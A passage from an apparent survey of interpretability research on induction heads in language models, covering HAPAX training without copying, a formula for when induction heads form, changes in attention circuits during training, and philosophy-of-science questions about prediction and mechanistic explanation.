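The ablations that compared function vector heads with induction heads used fully trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that removing a head from a trained model shows only whether the behaviour depends on that head at that stage. A head that no longer matters may have been necessary earlier in training. If function vector heads develop out of induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt conjectured, a model that never went through the phase change might never learn to name capital cities from a few examples.

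In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained language models without rewarding correct copying. They named the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. The models learned simple abstractive tasks at about the usual time, without the phase change. How much this shows depends on what HAPAX suppresses, which differs slightly from induction heads.

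### Attempts to suppress the heads directly

Şahin and colleagues first tried to stop induction heads from forming. They added a penalty to the loss equal to the average prefix-matching score of all heads, which they measured on separate sequences of repeated random tokens. The model stopped prefix matching on those sequences but kept matching and copying in ordinary text. When they measured the penalty on the training text instead, the scores fell everywhere, yet the model could still repeat random sequences. Its heads attended one position away from the usual one and copied the information from there.

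Resetting the heads didn't work either. Whenever a head's score passed 0.3, the researchers gave it new random weights, but a 160-million-parameter model ended up with about three times as many high-scoring heads as one trained without resets. When they also reset the optimizer state for those heads, training stalled. The models kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. The penalty experiment also shows that a model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy.

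### The masking rule

HAPAX therefore changes the loss. A token drops out of it if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the context. In symbols, the rule omits position j if there is an earlier position i with

(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

The training loss is the average over the remaining positions. The model still receives the omitted tokens as context for later predictions.

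If each word is one token, the first four tokens of "the red fox saw the red hen chase the red fox" all count towards the loss. The table continues from the fifth.

| Position | Token | Pair | Pair seen earlier? | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the | saw the | no | yes |
| 6 | red | the red | yes | no |
| 7 | hen | red hen | no | yes |
| 8 | chase | hen chase | no | yes |
| 9 | the | chase the | no | yes |
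| 10 | red | the red | yes | no |
| 11 | fox | red fox | yes | no |

"The" counts at positions 5 and 9, even though it has occurred before, because an induction head would not predict it from the preceding word.

At position 7, an induction head would wrongly predict "fox", and HAPAX counts this error toward the loss even though it leaves out correct copies. Every token that counts is one that has not yet followed the current token in that context, so a model can lower its loss by giving less probability to tokens that have. HAPAX therefore trains the model against copying as well as removing the reward for it. The rule also omits repeated pairs that any model of English can predict without induction, such as a second "of the".

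### The models

The paper mainly compares two models with 1 billion parameters, one trained with HAPAX and one trained normally. Both were trained with the settings of the Pythia models on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, over 19,900 steps. HAPAX omitted 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

This leaves the HAPAX model with fewer tokens to learn from, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control that omitted the same number of positions at random. After 5,000 steps, the control's validation loss was 2.70 nats, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, while the HAPAX model's was 3.76. The number of omitted tokens therefore can't explain the gap. If the whole gap falls on the 31.7% of tokens that HAPAX omits, its loss on those tokens is on average about 3.4 nats higher than the ordinary model's, so it typically gives the correct token about one thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model does.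 A model that only lacked induction heads would hardly do so badly on phrases like "of the". The researchers stopped the control at 5,000 steps, so it doesn't show how random masking would affect few-shot accuracy later in training.

A stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, also omits near-repeats. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84, so a head that matches vectors could treat them as the same. The variant omits a token if both members of its pair have a similarity above 0.3 to those of an earlier pair. This removes 52.5% of the tokens, many of which have little to do with copying. The researchers also trained an ordinary and a HAPAX model, each with 2.8 billion parameters, on 52.4 billion tokens.

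### What happened to copying

HAPAX reduced copying. The researchers gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and asked for the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter variant's was 89% lower. On repeated passages from Wikipedia, the HAPAX model improved at first, as it learned to predict English in general, then got worse as training continued.

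Its accuracy also fell on most of 28 extractive tasks. Asked to repeat the first of three listed words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. The answer in such a prompt normally hasn't followed a colon earlier, so HAPAX would not have omitted it. The suppression seems to have spread from repeated pairs to copying more generally.

### Few-shot accuracy without copying

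The abstractive tests used 34 tasks with five examples each. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with examples that never contained the right answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
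| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| All 34, 2.8 billion parameters | 23.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

In the standard test, the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model was only about one point behind the ordinary one. The deficit came entirely from the three sentence-level tasks, in which the model had to identify the topic of a news item, identify the sentiment of a sentence or answer a commonsense question. On the other 31 tasks, HAPAX averaged 20.4% and the ordinary model 18.8%.

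The sentence-level results show that the ordinary model relied largely on copying labels from the examples, even though these tasks count as abstractive. It got 64.6% right on sentiment, but only 2.7% when the right label was missing from the examples. When it had to name a musician's instrument, with only four possible answers, its accuracy dropped from 23.9% to zero under the same condition.

I doubt, though, that the HAPAX model's lead in the exclusion test reflects superior ability. The model was trained to predict only tokens that had not followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. The right answers in this test fit that pattern, because they are missing from the examples and so have not followed the separator earlier in the prompt. A model can therefore score better by ruling out answers it has already seen, even if it has not worked out the task. With two labels, ruling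 out the one in the examples leaves the right one. The larger HAPAX model scored 86.7% on sentiment in the exclusion test but 28.8% in the standard one, which looks much more like elimination than like judging sentiment.

Tasks with many possible answers are better evidence. In the standard test, the smaller HAPAX model beat the ordinary model on past tenses (78.2% to 55.3%), plurals (76.6% to 63.9%) and capital cities (42.3% to 29.6%). Avoiding earlier answers may explain part of the lead, but elimination alone can't produce the past tense of a verb. All three 1-billion-parameter models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples. Thresholded-HAPAX averaged only 10.9% in the standard test, yet it matched the ordinary model on capital cities and beat it on translation, perhaps because words in different languages are rarely similar enough for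 the rule to omit them.

### No phase change, and the same onset

In the ordinary model, prefix matching rose abruptly early in training, and 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a score above 0.8. In the HAPAX model, it developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps, and only one head reached a score above 0.8. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that the formation of induction heads depends strongly on how often token pairs repeat, because HAPAX training counts only pairs that are not repeats.

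Removing the need for induction heads seems to reduce their number even when copying remains useful. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate module for copying from the context. In a test on repeated random tokens, they had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. The models with the module also copied better than the ordinary ones, so a loss of copying does not explain why they had fewer induction heads.

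If the phase change were a precondition for abstractive few-shot learning, the HAPAX model should have learned such tasks later or not at all. Şahin and colleagues compared the timing in two additional pairs of runs with different random seeds. When the examples excluded the right answer, both the ordinary and HAPAX models scored below 3% until step 3,000, or roughly 6 billion tokens, and then improved together. The ordinary models were well past their phase change by then, since their token-loss difference had peaked at step 1,600.

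### Splitting the token-loss difference

The ordinary models in the additional runs reached a token-loss difference of 0.45 nats and then stayed near 0.42, about the level Olsson and colleagues had found. In the HAPAX models, the difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell below zero, meaning these models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

Late tokens complete a repeated pair more often than early ones. Suppose that 10% of tokens at the 50th position and 30% at the 500th complete such a pair, and that a model's loss is 1.4 nats on these tokens and 3.4 nats on all others. Its average loss is then 3.2 nats at the 50th position and 2.8 at the 500th. The token-loss difference is 0.4 nats, although the model predicts non-repeated tokens no better late than early. If the loss on repeated tokens were instead 5.4 nats, because the model gives them low probability, the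 difference would be −0.4 nats.

Şahin and colleagues separated the two effects by recalculating the difference from texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. On these texts, the ordinary model's difference rose gradually, and the HAPAX model did about as well. The sudden rise reported in 2022 therefore comes mainly from tokens that a model can copy.

This selection is itself biased because it keeps only tokens for which literal copying gives the wrong answer. An induction head can hardly help on these tokens and often makes the predictions worse. The harm is probably greater at the 500th position, where there are more earlier pairs to match. If other uses of context had also improved suddenly in the ordinary model, wrong copies could have hidden part of that improvement. The smooth HAPAX curve is more informative here because that model did little copying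 that could hide a jump.

The split also changes how one should read *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which claims direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. In models of up to 160 million parameters, removing the training samples that most influenced induction heads, many of them repetitive text such as XML, delayed the heads and reduced the use of context. Duplicating those samples had the opposite effects. The delay was temporary, and the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the samples. But the paper measured the use of context only by comparing losses early and late in a text, so its result is good evidence that repetitive data teaches copying but little evidence about abstractive tasks.

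### The heads that remained

HAPAX left the model with some ability to copy. Its accuracy on random sequences fell by two thirds, and the remaining accuracy must come from some form of copying, because random tokens can't be predicted any other way. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. These six still matched earlier prefixes but suppressed the tokens that had followed them, as one would expect from training that rewards a model for ruling out earlier continuations.

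Some of the matching may also arise without training that rewards it. Previous-token heads help with tasks other than induction, such as assembling words from several tokens, so HAPAX does not remove the reason for them to form. Şahin and colleagues took the output of the fourth layer from an ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer contained a previous-token head, and inserted it into the same network before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect was small, but the heads that responded were among the ordinary model's five best at prefix matching by the end of training. Two of the three best in the HAPAX model also responded. Random initial weights apparently give a few heads a slight tendency to match once an earlier layer supplies the previous token.

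Function vector heads and the concept heads described by Feucht and colleagues also developed in the HAPAX model. Removing function vector heads again hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing heads with high prefix-matching scores. The HAPAX results don't rule out the possibility that weak matching heads helped the function vector and concept heads develop.

### Which developmental claim is weaker now

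The HAPAX results count most against the version of the claim in which a model must go through the abrupt phase change, with its many strong copying heads, before it can learn abstractive tasks from examples. The HAPAX models learned several such tasks without it. The 2025 abstract called inductive copying "not essential" for learning abstractive mechanisms. The revised paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026), concludes more cautiously that the developmental link is weaker than previously hypothesized.

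The caution is justified because the main comparison used only one seed. Two additional pairs of runs showed the same pattern, but they used different hardware and a different number format. The 2.8-billion-parameter models are a useful check, but still small. Accuracy was also very low on many tasks. The smaller HAPAX model gave the right antonym 2.2% of the time and the ordinary model 0.7%, so neither had developed enough skill at antonyms to compare. Training of the smaller HAPAX model also stopped at step 19,900, not long after Yin and Steinhardt first saw function vector heads in the Pythia models, so most of the development of such heads may have been still to come.

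Two other versions of the claim could still be true. Some prefix matching, perhaps much weaker than in an ordinary model, may still be necessary. Ordinary models may also build function vector heads out of induction heads, even if they could manage without them. HAPAX shows that another route exists, and there are signs that its models took one. Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy close to zero, but did less damage to the HAPAX model. If anything, there is now more support for the claim that induction heads are needed for literal copying and for the sudden rise in the token-loss difference that comes with it.

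More demanding abilities take much longer to appear. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that defined endings for made-up words, showed three of four possible combinations and asked for the fourth. Models had to combine the definitions to answer correctly, and copying an ending from the most similar example gave a wrong answer. After 336 to 630 billion training tokens, the requested meaning began to affect a 7-billion-parameter model's answer more than the similar example did. The model chose the right form more often than chance from about 1.5 trillion tokens, but could not write it without being given options until about 3.6 trillion.

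Yang and colleagues also continued training a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that nearly eliminated ten copy-favouring heads' attention to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the right form, so copying had not been masking an ability the model already had. The HAPAX runs, which ended after 42 and 52 billion tokens, were far too short to show whether copying helps such an ability develop.

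## From 2025: Predicting when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues had claimed that induction heads form early and abruptly, but they did not say how many tokens into a given training run this would happen. Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts the onset from the training settings alone. Such a formula should explain why induction heads appeared after about 64 million tokens in some GPT-2 models but only after about 2 billion in Pythia.

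### A formula for the onset

The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of text samples in each weight update, and the context length C, which is the number of tokens in each sample. For every model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head during training, then fitted three straight segments to the curve: a flat start, a rise and a plateau. They defined the onset as the point where the first two segments meet, which is when the score begins to rise. The heads may take much longer to reach full strength.

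They then fitted the number of updates before the onset to powers of B and C, using 29 of their own models and six Pythia models:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update processes B × C tokens, so the number of tokens before the onset is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

By this formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed to form induction heads by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces the updates by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%. Using more text per update makes each update more effective, but less than proportionally.

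The researchers repeated six of the configurations with three random seeds. The table compares the average onset with the formula.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates observed | Updates by the formula | Tokens observed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 |
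| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 |

The formula gets the broad pattern right, with errors of up to about a third. Results varied much less between seeds than between configurations, so chance variation between runs is not a serious problem.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but this overstates how well the formula predicts onset. Both counts include the factor B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens, so even a rule that put the onset at the same number of updates in every model would give token counts that correlate with the observed ones. A better test is how well the formula predicts the number of updates in models left out of the fit. In five such tests, each leaving out seven models, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. This is still good, although the omitted models usually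 had settings similar to those of models in the fit.

Adding model size to the formula made almost no difference. With ten times as many parameters, the estimated number of updates changed by less than 1% (95% confidence interval: 26% fewer to 33% more). This supports the 2022 observation that models of very different sizes change at about the same time. However, every model in the fit above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model with the same batch size and context length. The paper mentions three orders of magnitude in model size, but the models range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of about 140.

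### Pythia and the small models of 2022

The Pythia models were trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, for which the formula predicts that induction heads form at 0.82 billion tokens, or about step 390. Measurements of Pythia 1B in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* agree with this. The paper scores each head by dividing its attention to the token an induction head should attend to by its average attention to other tokens. The head that eventually scored highest had a score of 0.2 at step 256 and 3.9 at step 512. By step 1,000, the best head in the model had reached 125. But this agreement is not an independent test, because the formula was based partly on Pythia 1B.

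The fit does not include the small models from 2022. Those models had a context length of 8,192 and processed about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch size of about 128. Neither paper applies the formula to them, but it gives 0.37 billion tokens, or about step 360, while Olsson and colleagues put the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. They saved a snapshot every 50 steps, so a rise beginning at step 360 should have been easy to see.

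Comparing an onset with a window that covers the whole rise accounts for only part of the gap, since even the start of the window is 2.7 times later than the predicted onset. Olsson and colleagues also located the window by the token-loss difference, which may lag behind the formation of the heads.

The learning rate may also have contributed. It reached its full value after 1.5 billion tokens in the 2022 models, but after only 10 million in Aoyama and colleagues' GPT-2 models. If the rate rose linearly and progress towards induction depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, the 2022 models would have needed about 1,010 steps, or 1.06 billion tokens, to make as much progress as 360 steps at the full rate. That is where the window begins. I would not put much weight on this match, because the Pythia models also increased their learning rate over the first 1% of training, or 1,430 steps,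 and they fit the formula without any such correction.

The most likely explanation is that the formula fails for long contexts. No model in the fit had a context longer than 2,048 tokens, and the benefit of longer contexts was already shrinking at that length. At a batch size of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only 11%, although the formula implies 35%. At a batch size of 128 and a context length of 1,024, the onset came after 970 updates. If contexts longer than 1,024 tokens bring no further reduction, the 2022 models would also need about 970 updates, or 1.02 billion training tokens. This again matches the start of the window, but with fewer assumptions.

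Aoyama and colleagues suggest why the benefit might run out. A longer context provides more text per update and more repeated pairs, but it also contains more wrong positions to attend to. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues (2025) had found that longer contexts delayed learning in a synthetic recall task, much as Muşat and colleagues' theory implies. In natural text, the extra text and repetition may outweigh the harder search only up to a certain length. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of a later onset at their longest contexts but consider the cause uncertain.

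The 2022 models also handled token positions differently from GPT-2, and their training data included code. No experiment shows how much either difference matters.

With a context length of 1,024, larger batches always made the onset earlier, but the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose beyond that. All of these models trained on the same billion tokens, so those with very large batches had few updates to learn anything else.

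### How much repetition a model needs

The formula doesn't include any property of the training text, but a model can't learn to continue repeated sequences if that text contains none. Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by a token that has followed it before.

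In "the red fox saw the red hen chase the red fox", five of the eleven tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 5/11, or 45%. Three of those five begin a repeated pair ("the red" twice and "red fox" once), so the reliability is 60%.

To vary these quantities separately, the researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and trained 60 models on it. Reliability mattered more than frequency. No induction heads formed when the reliability was 10%, even if 90% of tokens were repeats, whereas a frequency of 10% was enough once the reliability reached 30%. This makes sense because a model gains nothing by looking up a token whose earlier continuation rarely returns. The researchers summarized the boundary as

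reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

which is where their fitted model puts the best prefix-matching score at 0.5. At a frequency of 50%, the required reliability is 20%, and at a frequency of 10% it is 37%.

The boundary does not hold for natural text. In the paper's web text, passages of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 17% and a reliability of 7%, far below the boundary, yet models trained on them still formed induction heads. The artificial text spreads its repetitions evenly over passages and words, while in natural text they are concentrated in certain passages and probably in certain words, such as names. A model may learn more from a few very repetitive passages than the average suggests.

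Repetition alone also wasn't enough. The researchers generated some text in which each token was independent of the one before it, then imposed repetition with a frequency and a reliability of 90%. No head reached a high prefix-matching score, but other measures of copying rose, so some models may have learned to copy in a way that this score misses.

In natural text, more repetition made the rise steeper but did not clearly change when it began. The researchers varied the share of 64-token passages that contained a repeated pair. At 30%, no induction heads formed. At higher shares, the correlation between the share and the time of onset was −0.64, but with so few models this was not statistically significant, so an effect on timing remains possible. Reliability differs widely between real datasets. In contexts of 1,024 tokens, it is about 54% in the Pile, 30% in two other common collections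 and 14% in the web text used for the GPT-2 models.

### No single trigger in the training data

As *Mechanistic Data Attribution* had found, the samples that influence induction heads are spread evenly over training. Its method estimates how a head's score would change if training gave slightly more weight to one sample z:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here L(z) is the loss on the sample, f is a score for the head's behaviour, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to only that head's weights. H describes the curvature of the loss. The calculation approximates H because inverting it exactly would take too much computation. A sample has a large influence when learning from it moves the head's weights in a direction that changes the head's behaviour.

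The top 10% of samples contribute up to half of the total influence. Many of them are text such as lines of LaTeX, database records or a repeated meaningless string. Samples that influence one induction head also tend to influence other induction heads, but not other kinds of heads.

In the retraining experiments, removing or duplicating at most 10% of the samples changed how fast the heads formed, while doing the same with random samples had little effect. The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write code to generate more text like them. Text generated from the smallest model's samples made induction heads form faster in the larger models too.

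These results suggest that induction heads develop by accumulating small contributions from a lot of text, and that the mixture of text determines how fast they develop. This is consistent with a formula based on the number and size of updates, but less consistent with the finding that more repetition makes the rise steeper without changing when it starts. The two results could still be compatible, because a slower rise looks like a later start unless one estimates the onset separately, as Aoyama and colleagues did.

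### Three models with about a billion active parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (June 2026) compares Pythia 1B with two other openly released models: OLMo 1B, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

The paper's dates for the induction circuit, about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 20 billion or more in the other two, are weak evidence of when the onset occurred. In the main comparison, Pythia's snapshots jump from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, so the circuit could have formed at any point between them. A separate table, with the ratio of 125 at step 1,000, shows that Pythia had at least one strong induction head by 2.1 billion tokens. The first public snapshot is at 2 billion tokens for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE. If their contexts are 2,048 or 4,096 tokens long, the formula puts the onset before those snapshots,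 at 0.7 to 0.8 billion tokens in OLMo and 1.1 to 1.3 billion in OLMoE. The paper's date for OLMo is when three heads had passed a strict threshold. According to one of its tables, the first of them passed by 2 billion tokens, although the text gives about 10 billion.

Late snapshots are a common obstacle. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only family of released models with snapshots early enough for their purpose.

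The comparison doesn't show whether induction heads form abruptly in these models. The paper describes a gradual increase in attention sinks in Pythia and OLMoE and a sharp jump in OLMo, but those curves don't measure induction heads. One sentence in the introduction makes induction look gradual by contrasting a gradual ramp with a sharp jump, but the paper has no fine-grained curve of induction to support that.

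The paper also presents the long gap between induction heads and attention sinks as a correction to the single phase change described in 2022. Olsson and colleagues had not claimed that the two form at the same time, so there is little to correct. The paper also misstates the 2022 study's method and model sizes, describing it as an attribution analysis of models with up to 100 million parameters.

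A more valuable result is that the set of induction heads changed after the first ones formed. In each of the three models, of all the heads that passed the threshold either at first or at the end of training, only about a third passed it at both points. OLMo only gained heads, but in OLMoE the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely, with ratios falling from more than 150 to 3 or less. A model can apparently keep the ability while the heads responsible for it change. The steady token-loss difference of 2022 would not have revealed this.

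Ablations showed that some former induction heads still mattered at the end of training and others did not. Removing three of them from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the heads first formed, but did no harm by the end, when they had become attention sinks. One OLMoE head had instead come to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from only 4–5%. The standard induction circuit does not include this step, but the circuit that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2 does, so OLMoE may use something similar. Each model had only one training run, so it is impossible to tell how typical these changes are.

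### A temporary preference for the wrong name

The 2022 examples of errors that induction heads introduced, such as expecting "Dursley" after every "Mrs", came from single passages. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a similar but systematic error early in Pythia's training. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They counted how often a model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing would score 50%.

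| Model | Lowest accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 31.7% | 2,000 |
| Pythia 410M | 29.3% | 2,000 |
| Pythia 1B | 36.3% | 1,000 |

Accuracy started near 50%, fell to these values and later rose to nearly 100%. Nine other training runs of the 160-million-parameter model had the same dip. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling during the dip, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000. At the dip's lowest point, the model's most likely next token was neither name in almost 99% of cases, so the dip is a change in the model's relative preference between the two names.

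To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that made the wrong name more likely, including 21 of the 144 in the 160-million-parameter model. They tested these heads on new names and sentences by replacing each head's output at the last token with its average over sentences with no repeated name. This shifted the preference towards the right name at all three model sizes. In another test, they changed only what the heads read at the first "John", substituting the information for a different name. The heads then supported that name instead, which is good evidence that they copy names rather than just favour a wrong answer.

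The recovery came from a different head, as a model that could already copy names learned when not to. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the head that does most to lower the probability of the repeated name gives 93% of its attention to that name's second mention. That share was below 1% at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Transplanting the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, with everything else unchanged, raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%.

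The dip comes just after induction heads start to form in Pythia, but the copying heads may not be induction heads. Dahiya and Blondin did not test them on repeated random tokens. In the example sentence, a head that looked for an earlier occurrence of the last token, "to", would find "went to the store" and predict "the", not "John". The copying heads may be closer to those in one-layer models, which repeat an earlier token without checking what preceded it. Or they may match something more abstract, such as the role of a name in the sentence.

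Dahiya and Blondin also leave open why copying develops first. They suggest changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression. The HAPAX models could be a starting point, since their training discouraged copying from the beginning. If early copying causes the dip, the dip should be shallower or absent in those models.

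## What kind of prediction and generalization the case offers

Chris Olah noticed the loss bump before he could explain it. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the nineteenth century about how much it matters whether an observation comes before its explanation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory accommodates evidence that people already had when they constructed it, and predicts evidence that nobody had yet verified. William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill, in his debate with Whewell, thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. In the twentieth century, Imre Lakatos applied the distinction to whole research programmes, which keep a hard core of claims and adjust other hypotheses around it to fit the data. He counted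 a programme as progressing only if the adjustments also led to new facts.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why prediction seems to count for more than fitting known results. One person watches 99 coin flips, lists the results, and predicts that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 outcomes in advance, and the first 99 turn out right. Both make the same forecast for the last flip, but the second person's is more believable. The probability of getting 99 flips right by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method.

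John Maynard Keynes thought that a hypothesis gains no support merely from being proposed before the data are seen. People who propose one that early usually have some other reason for it, and that reason provides the extra support. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* also argues, against Maher, that the order of theory and evidence has no scientific significance. Under another criterion, use-novelty, a fact is novel evidence for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but it can still count as novel evidence for relativity if he did not use it in this way.

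### The bump and the smeared keys

The bump in Olah's two-layer model is not novel evidence by any of these standards, because he formed the hypothesis to explain it. The matching changes in other models are novel by at least one of them, because nobody needed those changes to form the hypothesis.

Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a defect only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting a theory to peculiarities of the data at hand. Olsson and colleagues took some precautions. They compared losses at other positions, trained some models only on books, and included one-layer models, in which the changes should not occur. But they mention in their statement of contributions that many iterations of experiments are not in the paper, so a reader cannot tell what else they tried.

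The smeared-key experiment looks more like a prediction. If induction heads cause the improvement, a one-layer model should improve once its keys include the previous token. However, the paper presents this prediction together with the result. It gives no date for the prediction and mentions no plan written in advance, so it does not establish that the prediction came first.

The one-layer result still has strong use-novelty. Elhage and colleagues had published the circuit three months earlier, including the role of the previous token in the keys. Anyone who accepted that circuit and believed that induction heads cause the improvement could have derived the outcome without seeing a smeared-key model.

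The prediction also meets Alan Musgrave's criterion, by which a fact is novel if the best rival theory does not imply it. Under the main rival theory, many kinds of cooperation between layers develop at once and together improve the use of context. This theory gives no reason to expect a phase change in a one-layer model.

Suppose this outcome had a probability of 90% under the induction hypothesis and 10% under the rival. Observing it would then multiply the odds in favour of the induction hypothesis by nine, no matter when the prediction was made. The date matters only because it can help rule out selective reporting. If researchers tried five different modifications and reported the one that worked, the chance of at least one success under the rival would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Even if success were certain under the induction hypothesis, the odds would then rise by a factor of only 2.4.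 Nothing in the paper suggests selective reporting, but a dated prediction about one particular design would have ruled it out.

Later theory provided a clearer case of a new fact. Edelman and colleagues calculated that, while the circuit forms, the first layer should come to attend more to tokens at odd distances than at even ones. They then found that pattern in full transformers, where no one would have looked for it without the calculation.

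The broad claim of 2022 does less well by Lakatos's standard. Extending the hypothesis from literal copying to matching by resemblance made it harder to refute, because almost any head that makes good use of earlier text could fit that description. The idea did lead to new facts, but Feucht and colleagues found separate token and concept heads, which counted against the original version.

### What a mechanistic explanation must show

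Two explanations can predict the same outputs and still describe different processes. A program that finds an earlier occurrence of a text's last word and returns the word that followed it would often agree with an induction circuit, but it wouldn't describe what the attention heads do. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They require a mechanistic explanation to have explanatory faithfulness as well, meaning that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. It must also describe causes inside the model and be open to refutation.

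The circuit in two-layer attention-only models comes closest to meeting this standard. Its intermediate step copies each token into the next position, and Elhage and colleagues could find that step in the weights. Adam Scherlis's substitutions tested the two heads separately. For large models, the 2022 definition covers only behaviour and does not specify the steps that produce it.

Under the philosopher Carl Craver's test of mutual manipulability, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Token-copying heads pass both halves of the test for literal copying. Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense after Feucht and colleagues removed these heads, and a repeated sequence makes the heads attend to what followed the first occurrence. In larger models, induction heads seem to fail the first half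 of the test for few-shot learning, judging by Yin and Steinhardt's ablations that spared function vector heads.

James Woodward, another philosopher of science, uses "invariance" to mean how far a causal relation remains stable when someone intervenes on the cause. Invariance comes in degrees, so a relation can explain what happens within a limited range even if it breaks down outside it. The relation between induction heads and the sudden rise in the token-loss difference has a fairly wide range, since it held in transformers of different depths, on different training data, and when smeared keys made induction heads possible in one layer. When HAPAX training discouraged copying, the strong heads and the sudden rise both largely disappeared. The relation between induction heads and few-shot accuracy has a narrower range because it weakens as models grow.

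The timing is less stable than the relation itself because it depends on the training settings. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models trained on synthetic data easily learned induction from contexts of only four tokens. He thought the minimum context length depended on how useful induction was for the data rather than on the model.

### When several explanations pass the same test

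In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability tests single out one explanation. They trained small networks on logic gates such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "x or y, but not both", or as "x without y, or y without x". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate results.

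The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. First, they listed every part of a network that could compute XOR perfectly on its own, and every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. Second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. Neurons qualified only if swapping their values between runs affected the network's output exactly as swapping the values of the corresponding steps affected the algorithm's output.

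In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the first search found 85 parts that worked, with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second search tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. When the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000.

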